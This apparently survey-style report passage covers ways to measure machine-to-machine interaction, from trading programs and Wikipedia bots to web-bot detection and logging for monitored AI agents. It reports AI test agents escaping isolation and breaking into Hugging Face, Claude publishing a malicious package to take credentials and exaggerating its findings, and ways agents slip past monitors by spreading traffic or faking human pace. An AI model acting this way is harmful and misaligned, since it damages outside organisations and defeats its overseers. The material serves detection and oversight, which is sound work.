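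Holtz warns that short paths and heavy tails arise in many networks without any social exchange. A single script can create short paths, because any two accounts it has commented on are two steps apart. Half of the accounts in his graph had replied to at most one other account, while the mean was 11.7, so a small number of prolific repliers made many of the connections.

The studies disagree about clustering. Hou and Ji report that Moltbook is more clustered than almost any human network they compared, while *Exploring Agent Interactions* calls its clustering low. Holtz's figures suggest how both could be right. He gets 0.043 with the formula for the whole network, but 0.470 when he calculates clustering for each account and takes the average. To see how the two can differ so much, suppose a script has commented on 100 accounts, which otherwise interact only in 50 separate pairs. Each ordinary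 account has two contacts, the script and its partner, and these two are in contact, so its own clustering is 1. The average over all accounts is 0.99. The whole-network formula instead gives the share of three-account chains whose two ends are also in contact. Most of these chains have the script in the middle, and their ends are rarely in contact, so the figure for the whole network is 0.03.

The strongly connected component is a more relevant measure for detecting feedback between machines. It is a set of accounts in which following the arrows can lead from any member to any other. Influence that travels along the arrows can return to its starting point only inside such a set. *Exploring Agent Interactions* counts 366 of these components in a graph that had about 380 accounts, judging by its density and average degree. Nearly every account was therefore a component by itself, and at most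 a few dozen could have belonged to any loop. The graph may miss some loops, because agents also read posts without answering them. In the E-mini graphs, the largest component contained 9% of the traders on average and 52% at most.

### Sixteen accounts in the Flash Crash

The 2010 Flash Crash seems to be a case of very high reciprocity. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) used records that identified both accounts in every E-mini trade. It classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very often but rarely held a large position. In the last 14 seconds before an automatic pause, these 16 accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. The regulators' joint report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*,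 called this a "hot potato" effect, with the same positions "rapidly passed back and forth".

The totals alone don't prove that the programs traded with one another. If the 16 accounts had traded only with outsiders, buying 13,600 contracts and selling 13,400, the volume and the change in holdings would have been the same. Kirilenko and colleagues compared volume with holdings and did not report reciprocity, although their records would have allowed them to count trades within the group directly.

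If the programs did mostly trade with one another, reciprocity within the group was probably close to 100%. The market is anonymous, so no program could select a particular partner to trade back with, but sixteen accounts form only 240 directed pairs. By the formula for chance reciprocity, 1,000 trades spread at random over those pairs would give 98%. The same formula gave 0.013% for Li's accounts. Machines that pair up at random can therefore have almost any reciprocity, depending on how many there are and how often they interact.

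Kirilenko and colleagues think the programs traded among themselves because their usual partners had become unable or unwilling to trade. In the published version of *The Flash Crash*, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A monitor that checked each program for unusual behaviour might therefore have missed the episode, while one that tracked who traded with whom could have caught it. People were still involved on a longer timescale, since the fall followed a mutual fund company's decision to sell 75,000 contracts, but the exchange's automatic five-second pause interrupted the trading.

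### Bots that undo each other's edits

On Wikipedia, unlike on Moltbook, people and bots work on the same pages under similar rules. The bots do chores such as fixing links and removing vandalism. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and three colleagues studied reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of a page, from the site's first ten years. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Reverts also tended to be more evenly split between two bots than between two people, where one side often did most of the reverting. Bots reverted each other slowly, with a typical gap of about a month.

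A bot makes far more edits than most people, so some of the difference in numbers is expected. Geiger and Halfaker raised a deeper objection in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They repeated the analysis, read the bots' edit summaries and looked at the context of the edits. They found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance, and some were closer to cooperation.

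Redirects, which send readers from an old title to the current one, show how the graph can link two bots that aren't responding to each other. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot updates the redirects that point to it. A year later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot changes the redirects back. The log now records the second bot reverting the first. If this happens repeatedly and each bot sometimes reverts the other, the graph will show a mutual link between them, even though a person's decision triggered every bot edit.

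Comparing bots with people on the same site avoids borrowing a baseline from another platform, but a link may still mean something different for each group. An analyst would also have to sample some links and find out what caused them, as Geiger and Halfaker did.

### Searching for tightening groups

An average over a whole platform can hide a small group of agents that work closely together. Tomašev and colleagues want to find such groups. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that can do together what none of them can do alone, and that people might not notice right away. They propose searching the interaction graph for subgraphs (subsets of agents and the links between them) that are "solidifying into an intelligence core". Signs would include stable membership, heavy traffic within the group and sudden jumps in the problems the agents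 can solve. They do not report a test of the idea.

One existing tool is the k-core, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) applied to Moltbook. To find the 3-core, for instance, an analyst deletes every account with fewer than three contacts and repeats this until every remaining account has at least three contacts among the others. Finding the core every week would show whether the same accounts stay in it.

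To tell whether a group is tightening, the analyst also needs to know how much of its activity is between members. If 16 accounts do 30% of all trading, random pairing would put about 30% of their trading within the group. A rise in that share to 80%, with no change in the accounts' total volume, would be a clear sign of tightening. This measure resembles the matching ratio R, except that the analyst has to find the group instead of relying on a label. A search through thousands of groups will turn up some that look tight by chance, so the analyst should run the same search on rewired graphs for comparison.

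A dense core may also be the wrong shape to look for. Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that produce a financial report. Agent A asks B to collect company filings, C extracts the figures, D analyses them, and A writes the summary. If each agent hands its work straight to the next, the graph is a ring from A through B, C and D back to A. Every link runs one way, so reciprocity is zero. Clustering is also zero. If A instead sends out each task and collects each result itself, every link runs both ways and reciprocity is 100%, although the work and the degree of human involvement are the same. Both graphs are strongly connected, so a search for loops would find either one, but a search for a 3-core would find neither.

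Tomašev and colleagues point out that identity is also hard to track because owners can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can create helpers. If the four agents restart under new names every morning, a stable group will look like a new one each day. One owner with twenty accounts can also look like a close alliance of independent agents. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in a market to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, which would let an analyst merge accounts before searching.

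A correctly identified core may still include people. Tomašev and colleagues expect that some groups of agents may hire people for narrow tasks while the agents set the goals. A person who checks one figure for agent C would be part of the ring. Whether that person could stop the report depends on permissions that the graph does not record.

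## Measuring automated traffic on the web

Most visitors to a website never log in, so its owner can't draw a graph of who interacts with whom. The owner does have a log of requests, which are the messages a browser or other program sends to get a page, an image or some data. Companies that carry or protect traffic for many sites sort these requests into human and automated ones. People often cite the automated share as a sign that machines are taking over the internet, and recent estimates of it range from 29% to 57.5%.

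### Competing estimates

Cloudflare delivers pages for a large part of the web and sells tools for blocking bots (programs that make requests automatically) or charging them for access. In June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people for the first time, with 57.5% of requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. That figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that hold a page's text and structure. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objected that Cloudflare's own dashboard showed that about two-thirds of all traffic was human.

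Bots were also already making most HTML requests in 2025. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* divided HTML requests between people and bots, and by PPC Land's account people made only 43.5% of them that year, one percentage point more than in June 2026.

Other estimates come from companies with different customers. Imperva, which published the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), sells protection against bots. So does HUMAN Security, whose representative gave an estimate in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). The lowest figure for all bots, reported in The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026), comes from Fastly, which runs a content delivery network and sells security services. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, compares visits by AI bots with visits by people, as Digiday reports. Cloudflare's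 latest quarterly figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

| Company and period | Automated share | What it counts | Whose traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | 57.5% | Requests for HTML | Sites on its network |
| Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | 35.5% | All requests | Sites on its network |
| Imperva, 2025 | 53% | All requests, including API calls | Its customers |
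| HUMAN Security, 2025 | About 50% | Interactions with sites | Some of its customers |
| Fastly, July–September 2025 | 29% | Requests | Its network |
| TollBit, October–December 2025 | About 3%, AI bots only | Visits | Publishers' sites |

*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for web access, warns that the Imperva and Cloudflare figures are not directly comparable and that neither counts AI agents separately.

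All of these companies sell products that a high figure makes more attractive, though that doesn't prove bias. Their customers may also be unusual, since a shop that buys bot protection has probably had trouble with bots. Figures for single sites vary even more. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and crawlers made up 80–95% of traffic to a site with water-quality data for New York State. Cloudflare's June data also show a large difference between countries, with a bot share of 76.6% in Singapore, which has many data centres, and 11.8% in Mexico.

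Figures for AI traffic are particularly easy to misread. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. A company representative told MediaPost that about 2% of all the traffic it observed was agentic. Both figures can be true only if nearly all of that traffic was AI-driven, so he probably meant 2% of AI-driven traffic.

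Figures from Akamai, another delivery network, have a similar problem. *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (Akamai, 2026) states that AI bots made up 47.9% of all commerce traffic in December 2025. A month earlier, Akamai (2025) had put AI bots at nearly 1% of bot traffic on its platform. If both figures were right, all commerce traffic, human and automated, would be at most about a fiftieth of Akamai's bot traffic. The 47.9% may instead be commerce's share of AI bot activity.

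### Pages and requests

The share of traffic attributed to bots can vary widely depending on whether one counts sessions, page requests or all requests. In *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives*, AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson (2013) studied two million requests to the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. Robots accounted for 91% of sessions and 93% of page requests, but made only five requests for every four made by people when all requests were counted. This is because a person's browser automatically fetches a page's images and style files, which robots usually skip.

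The labels exaggerate this contrast. Most of the sessions labeled as robots got that label because they requested fewer than one image for every ten pages. A person whose browser had already stored the images would also count as a robot under this rule.

The same effect explains part of the gap between Cloudflare's two figures. Singh, Gray and colleagues (2006) noted in *SkyServer Traffic Report* that the home page of SkyServer, an online astronomy archive, took 20 requests to display if the browser had none of its files stored. If every human page view took 20 requests and bots fetched only HTML, bots, which fetch 57.5% of pages, would make only 6% of all requests. They actually make about 35%, so browsers must be reusing many stored files, or bots must be fetching a lot besides pages.

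### Classifying a request

To identify automated traffic, a site usually starts with the user-agent string, a line in each request that names the software sending it. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot. But the sender can give a false name. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. Many other bots pose as ordinary browsers. In Cloudflare's June data, 78.6% of bot requests named Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human requests.

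A site can catch impostors by comparing a request's IP address with the range the operator publishes. This works for crawlers in known data centres, but not for an agent that runs on its owner's laptop and sends requests from the owner's home IP address.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that developers publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges for only 7 of the 30 agents it covers. Six use Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses. For 21 agents, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Some may do so anyway, since the Index relied on public documents and did not test the agents. Companies also disagree about whether an agent should have to identify itself. Perplexity argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, while Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser,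 Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

Cryptographic signing makes a name much harder to fake. The operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent signs parts of each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check who signed them and whether they were altered. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, would extend the method to other bots. But a valid signature identifies the operator and doesn't show whether a person asked for the page. An unsigned request could come from a person or from a bot that doesn't sign.

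When a site has no reliable name for a visitor, it can look at the browser's fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and processor type. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested this with seven AI browsing agents and 56 students, who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. Using fingerprints alone, the paper's classifier scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints because they ran on the same computers.

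Typing, scrolling and mouse movements raised the score to 0.999. Several agents pasted text whole or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

The result probably overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tested it on the same agents and tasks that they had trained it on. Developers could also change some of the telltale behaviour. For example, the source code of one agent, Browser Use, specifies an 18-millisecond pause between keys, which a developer could raise to 180.

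In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agents with 100% accuracy by combining behaviour with technical details of the connection. For instance, 89% of Browser Use's requests had header combinations that no real browser would send. But after only three requests, the score was just above 0.6, so a site that has to decide quickly would make many more mistakes.

### Sessions of people and robots

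A site can also look for disguised robots by examining the timing and order of requests. Analysts group a visitor's requests into sessions, starting a new one after a pause of, for example, 10 or 30 minutes. *Contrasting Web Robot and Human Behaviors with Network Models* (Brown and Doran, 2018) reports that in 2016 logs from Wright State University, people made about 8 requests per session and robots about 38. On the Wayback Machine, people averaged 9 pages per session and robots 10, although robot sessions lasted 10 minutes, compared with 5 for people.

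The Wayback robots left longer and less regular gaps between page requests than people did. In a typical session, the gaps averaged 40 seconds for robots and 19 for people, with standard deviations of 37 and 11 seconds. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.9 for robots and 0.6 for people. Li's timing test on Moltbook was based on the opposite assumption, that automated accounts would be more regular.

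Singh and colleagues had assumed the same about SkyServer, but the pauses of both people and programs seemed to follow a power law. Extreme cases were easy to spot, such as a session that requested 2.5 million pages in 140 hours. But a typical search-engine crawler fetched about 10 pages in 100 seconds, which a person could also do. They eventually "despaired of an automatic way to recognize human users and bots" from statistics.

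Brown and Doran found a somewhat clearer difference in how robots and people navigate. They graphed each group's traffic, with a point for each page or file and an arrow from each one to whatever the visitor requested next. Robots produced 2.1 arrows per point and people 1.3, though the robots also made more than twice as many requests. Reciprocity was about 5% in both graphs, so going back to the previous page was equally rare. The study identified robots from a database of known names and addresses, so a well-disguised robot could have been counted as human.

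AI agents also differ in timing. Kang and colleagues ran each agent 30 times on the same tasks. Claude sent requests quickly and consistently, while Gemini was slow but even. ChatGPT acted in short bursts with long pauses, and seven of its runs took about 700 seconds. The researchers attribute these differences to the design of each agent and warn that they may change with the task.

### A person asks and a machine clicks

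Suppose a hospital buyer asks an AI assistant to compare glove prices. The assistant fetches one page from each of six suppliers, and the buyer clicks a link in its answer. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, counts these two kinds of request separately. It counts a request as a fetch if it carries an assistant's name, such as ChatGPT-User, and the network provider has verified it as a bot. It counts a request as a referred visit if it appears to come from a person who followed a link from an assistant. In this example, six of the seven requests (86%) are automated, even though a person's question prompted all of them.

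If she instead gives the task to an agent in her own browser, the suppliers' logs may show seven human visits. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that AI browsers appear in site logs as ordinary Chrome and can load advertisements and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. A site can therefore count human-prompted activity as automated and an agent's activity as human. The bot share could also rise because people ask assistants more questions. Cloudflare reports that "user action" crawling, in which AI bots fetch pages in response to users, increased more than fifteenfold in 2025.

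The pages an agent visits also don't show how much a person was involved. HUMAN Security found that 77% of agent traffic went to product and search pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. It describes the checkouts as transactions without direct human involvement. But according to the Index, ChatGPT Agent, for example, requires its user's approval at checkout, and the shop's log would not show that approval.

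### The Inversion

Misclassified traffic can also corrupt the standard that a detector uses to judge later traffic. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that, at one point in 2013, YouTube had received as much traffic from bots posing as people as from real visitors. Some employees feared that its fraud filters would start to treat bots as genuine and people as fake, a prospect engineers called "the Inversion".

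A filter that flags unusual views could start flagging people once bots make up most of the traffic. Suppose it flags views whose length is far from the median. People watch for one to ten minutes, while bots leave after exactly 31 seconds. If bots make 40 of every 100 views, the median is a human viewing time and the bots stand out. If they make 60, the median is 31 seconds and the filter flags the people.

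A real filter would use many more measurements, but it would face the same risk if it learned what is normal from unlabelled traffic. The adaptive control charts that Helm and colleagues tested on AI agents had a related weakness, because their limits moved with gradual changes. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting participants they knew were human. A website could similarly use a sample of verified visitors, but it would have to renew the sample as people's habits changed.

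Published shares can also shift because a company changes how it labels traffic. TechnologyChecker noticed that Cloudflare's bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026 and stayed high for the rest of the month. The rise appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which suggests a change in classification rather than in behaviour. In June, Anthropic's share of requests from verified bots rose from under 2.5% to 12.7%, probably because Cloudflare had begun to recognise one of Anthropic's agents. As with the edited instructions on Moltbook, an analyst could easily mistake either change for a surge in machine activity.

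### Traffic share and interaction

Machines can make up most of a site's traffic without interacting with one another, so the automated share of traffic does not measure interaction, even if every request is classified correctly. The two Amazon booksellers in 2011 each changed their price about once a day in response to the other. If their programs read each other's pages once a day, the loop needed only two requests a day. If a search crawler also read each page a hundred times a day, it would make over 99% of the automated requests without affecting the prices. Blocking the crawler would greatly reduce the automated share but leave the pricing loop intact.

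To find such a loop, an analyst would need to know what each program did after reading a page. One bookseller's log might show the rival's program checking a price, but the rival's response would be a new price on another page. The analyst would have to combine both sellers' request logs with their price histories and test whether each price change depended on the other seller's last change.

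## Timing in automated cyberattacks and defence

Some automated attacks spread faster than people could respond long before language models existed. At about 12:30 a.m. New York time on January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began copying itself between computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over 90% of vulnerable machines.

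### Worms and a contest without people

Slammer spread slowly compared with the speed of trading programs. In the one second that a person needs to notice a danger and act, the number of infected machines grew by only about 8%. But administrators had to find out what was happening and decide what to block before they could act. Many sites had filters in place within an hour, which Moore and colleagues call quick, yet even the earliest filters came after almost every vulnerable machine was infected.

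The same response would have worked much better against Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes. An hour is less than two doubling times for Code Red but more than 400 for Slammer.

Some of the best data on Slammer came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. No one had a legitimate reason to contact its addresses, so the researchers could treat arriving packets as signs of the worm without judging whether they came too fast for a person to have sent them.

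Another machine directly caused every infection after the first, so the spread was machine-only in causation as well as speed. But a branching ratio calculated afterwards would not reveal how explosive the spread was. If the worm started on one machine and infected 75,000 in total, other machines caused 74,999 of the infections, and the average machine infected almost exactly one more. A slow worm that reached every vulnerable machine would give the same figure. The difference appears only in the first minutes, when each infected machine was infecting about seven others per minute.

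In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven computers looked for flaws in the same software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies without human help. The contest showed that automated attack and defence can run at the same time. Its rules excluded people, so nobody had to detect whether the interaction was machine-only.

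### Decoys that time their visitors

A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate visitors. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used ten internet addresses to look for language-model agents among ordinary attackers. They hid instructions in the text the server displayed, such as a request to return a particular command. A simple script would ignore the request, while an agent or a person might follow it. They then meant to use response time to tell agents from people. In their own tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

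By January 2025, after about three months, the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One visitor followed the hidden instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed it but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that this was a person. So the eight are visitors that followed the instruction, but not all of them passed the timing test.

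A rate of one agent per million attempts is a poor guide to how many attackers used agents, because a single script can make thousands of attempts. The count also leaves out any agent that ignored the hidden text.

Speed alone would not have separated the agents from the ordinary scripts, most of which also answered in under 1.7 seconds. The threshold is also specific to the agents of 2024. An agent that reasons for half a minute before each command would look like a person, and an operator can make any agent wait. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of detecting AI systems outside human control based partly on 14 expert interviews, rated only one of twelve signs low in value: activity at a non-human pace, because it is easy to mimic. This rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the slow visitor to the honeypot illustrates the problem.

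Hidden instructions are also becoming less useful as agents get better at rejecting them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that ask for something an attacker would expect to provide, such as a written record of a change, before handing over fake credentials. They used the wording of the agent's text and any model name it gave to identify, with 90–92% accuracy, which of 15 models was attacking.

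One decoy also held a connection open to measure how long the attacker's software waited before timing out, because the programs that run agents have different time limits. Together with two other probes, this correctly identified which of four programs was running the agent in 92% of runs. An agent that types slowly to pass as human would still reveal its time limit, unless its operator had changed that too.

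These methods identify which agent is attacking, so they help most when the defender already knows the attacker is an agent. The text classifier picks the most similar known model, and would do so even if a person had written the text. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues and 19% when they did not.

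### People at the checkpoints

The company that runs a model used in an attack can see much more of the attack than the targets can. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. At the operation's peak, Claude made several requests per second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

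It is unclear what "effort" measures here. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 3–5% of the working time, but they chose the targets and decided whether each attack should go further.

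Viewed over a full day, the campaign was human-mediated, but it was machine-only for hours at a time. At one operation per second, Claude would have taken between 3,600 and 14,400 steps before the first of these reviews. The high request rate rules out a person typing each command, but it is the total for several copies of Claude working on different targets, and each victim would have seen only part of it. According to Anthropic, the campaign was eventually detected because the activity was sustained.

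The operators kept checking partly because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. A more reliable model would give them less reason to check.

A case from May 2026 seems to have run with fewer pauses. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports an intrusion, recorded by the cloud security company Sysdig, in which an agent apparently handled everything after the first entry. The agent copied a database less than an hour after that entry. Its traffic came from 11 network addresses. If an attacker spreads its requests evenly over 11 addresses, the gaps between requests from each one are about 11 times as long, so a monitor that times each address separately could mistake the agent for somebody much slower.

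### Delays before anyone noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude had also reached other organisations' systems during tests. The table shows how long each case took to discover.

| Case | Activity began | Discovery | What revealed it |
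|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on the internet | July 8 | July 19 | Alert about unusual identity-related requests |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11 | Week of July 13 | AI system that sorts security alerts |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | Search of test transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Search of transcripts that the first search had missed |

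OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its technical report. On June 27 it received an alert about agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and found that agents were using a shared software server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable, and staff took it offline the next day. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet a day later.

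On June 27, people looked and could have acted but chose not to, so the agents ran unchecked for much longer than the time to the first alert.

The agents communicated a great deal, but no single agent had to be especially fast. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The whole group made around ten posts a minute, an average of 58 per agent over the five days. The agents answered one another's questions and assigned one another work without human involvement, so this was a machine-only regime in the causal sense. They all belonged to OpenAI, so it could stop them all once it decided to.

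Hugging Face's records also show a slower attack than its reputation suggests. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. For July 11, the busiest day, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. A small team of people could keep up that pace for a while. But the agents were much faster in bursts. According to Anzenna, a security vendor, they gained full control of two server clusters within one second.

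Over a weekend, the attackers gained administrative access to several clusters less than 13 hours after compromising the first machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to earlier that week. Its AI system had combined several ambiguous signals into a warning, but Anzenna reports that the system neither raised the severity nor alerted the person on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. After the intrusion, it also used AI to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days.

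Anthropic's incidents raised no alarm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing by the time Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious. In each of the runs behind the four incidents, one copy of Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to step in.

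Internet access was a useful sign because these tests were supposed to have none. It would not have been a useful sign in a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

We know of all these cases because somebody investigated and published them, so they can't show how long an intrusion typically takes to spread or how long a defender typically takes to respond. The security companies that comment on them also sell faster detection. The test incidents are also unusual because the developers had switched off safeguards that their released models have. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

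### Crowds and the sizes of attacks

Johnson suggested in a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), that his crowding model of market crashes could also apply to cyber conflict. The release gives the idea one sentence and no data. An analyst would need data on many attacks of known size and duration, including some at human speed, to test it the way Johnson tested markets.

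The worms provide only two data points on size. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and the much slower Code Red over 359,000, so the faster worm probably infected fewer. The number of vulnerable machines limited both, whatever their speed. The Hugging Face record is more detailed and groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. An analyst could check whether the cluster sizes follow a power law, but the result would depend on how Hugging Face defined the clusters, and it would describe only one attack, with no human-paced attack for comparison.

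The mechanism is also different. Crowding among traders makes a price move larger, but crowding among identical copies of Slammer slowed the worm because they competed for the same bandwidth. OpenAI's agents converged on one target by exchanging messages, while the traders in Johnson's model never communicate.

### Loops between attacker and defender

A very fast attack can be entirely one-sided. The Slammer worm sent out copies of itself without waiting for any reply, and its victims' defences had no effect on what it did next. In a loop, by contrast, the attacker's action triggers an automated defence, which triggers the attacker's next action.

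Suppose a filter blocks a share p of an agent's attempts, and each block prompts q new attempts on average. The branching ratio is then pq, so one initial attempt leads to 1/(1 − pq) attempts on average, including itself. If the agent retries once after every block, it makes 10 attempts on average against a filter that blocks 90% of them, and 100 against one that blocks 99%. In both cases the last attempt succeeds. A better filter therefore makes the loop longer and gives the defender more chances to notice it. An agent that learns from each block would get through sooner.

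Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports a similar case, in which defences blocked many attempts over several days while the agent kept retrying, and nobody reacted. Monitoring systems often log blocked attempts as routine information. Kaspersky, which sells security software, recommends raising the priority when the number of blocked attempts jumps. Such a rule could detect an agent even if it were no faster than a person, but a persistent person or a simple script would also trigger it.

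In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude and a security company's automatic scanner responded to each other's actions with no person involved. Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The scanner installed the package to inspect it, which exposed the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic reports that Claude published three versions of the package. If a removal prompted one of the later versions, there was another round of automated action and response. Readers could check this in the transcript that Anthropic has released.

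To measure such loops, an analyst needs records from both sides. These exist for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face has its own security logs and much of the agents' action log, and OpenAI has transcripts of the agents' reasoning. With all of these, an analyst could work out which attempts were reactions to a block and how quickly they followed. A defender normally has only its own log, where a new attempt looks the same whether a block, a timer or a person prompted it.

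## Building a monitor for deployed AI agents

An operator who decides in advance what to log can record causes that outsiders have to infer. For AI agents, five fields would support most of the measurements described so far: who acted, on whom, when, what triggered the action, and when a person last approved or interrupted the work. Current software can supply some of the data for each field but often doesn't record it, and different companies hold the records that do exist.

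### Five fields to log

Suppose 400 hospitals buy gloves through an online marketplace, where their purchasing agents negotiate with suppliers' agents. The log entry for one counter-offer might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Common gap in current records |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent 212, owned by Northgate Hospital | The software has a name, but the owner does not appear |
| On whom | Agent 31, owned by a glove supplier | Agents make contact through a shared file or web page |
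| When | 02:14:07 UTC | Clocks differ between companies |
| Trigger | Offer 8841 from agent 31 | The cause was not a request, but something the agent read an hour earlier |
| Last human act | Buyer set a price limit at 16:52 | A program may have given the approval |

The log's trigger field needs at least three possible values: another agent's action, a schedule and a person's instruction. Two can apply at once. If a scheduled heartbeat wakes an agent at 2 a.m. and it answers another agent's new offer, the log should record both the schedule and the offer.

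The last field should include what the person did, because a buyer who reads an offer and corrects the quantity has more control over the deal than one who set a price limit a month ago. With this field, an analyst can count an agent's steps since the last human act instead of estimating the number from T/τ.

A marketplace could make the fields a condition of entry, as futures exchanges do with Tag 1028, and audit them for false entries.

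### What the protocols carry

Many agents communicate through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases and payment services, while Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages and tasks between agents. Both can work with tracing, which follows a request through several programs. The first program gives the request an identifier, and each later program passes it on with the identifier of the step that called it. An analyst who collects all the records can rebuild the chain of steps.

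According to a preview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's July 2026 version standardizes the names of the trace fields, so that one trace can run from the agent's application through a tool server to whatever the server calls next. The trace identifies the trigger for any step in that chain. But if an agent reads a rival's price, stores it and changes its own price at the next heartbeat, the change would normally start a new trace. Tracing would therefore probably have missed the loop between the two Amazon booksellers.

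Software can also pass on a trace without recording it. MCP's official Ruby SDK does this and leaves the recording to the operator, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Kludex (2026) added tracing to the Python SDK in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*, but the tracing records nothing until the user sets it up. The 2025 documentation for A2A recommends but does not require that clients and servers take part in tracing.

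A2A's identifiers don't fill this gap. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that each broker (a program that passes tasks between agents) creates its own identifiers for the requests it receives. An order that passes through three brokers therefore gets three sets of identifiers, and nothing in them links the sets.

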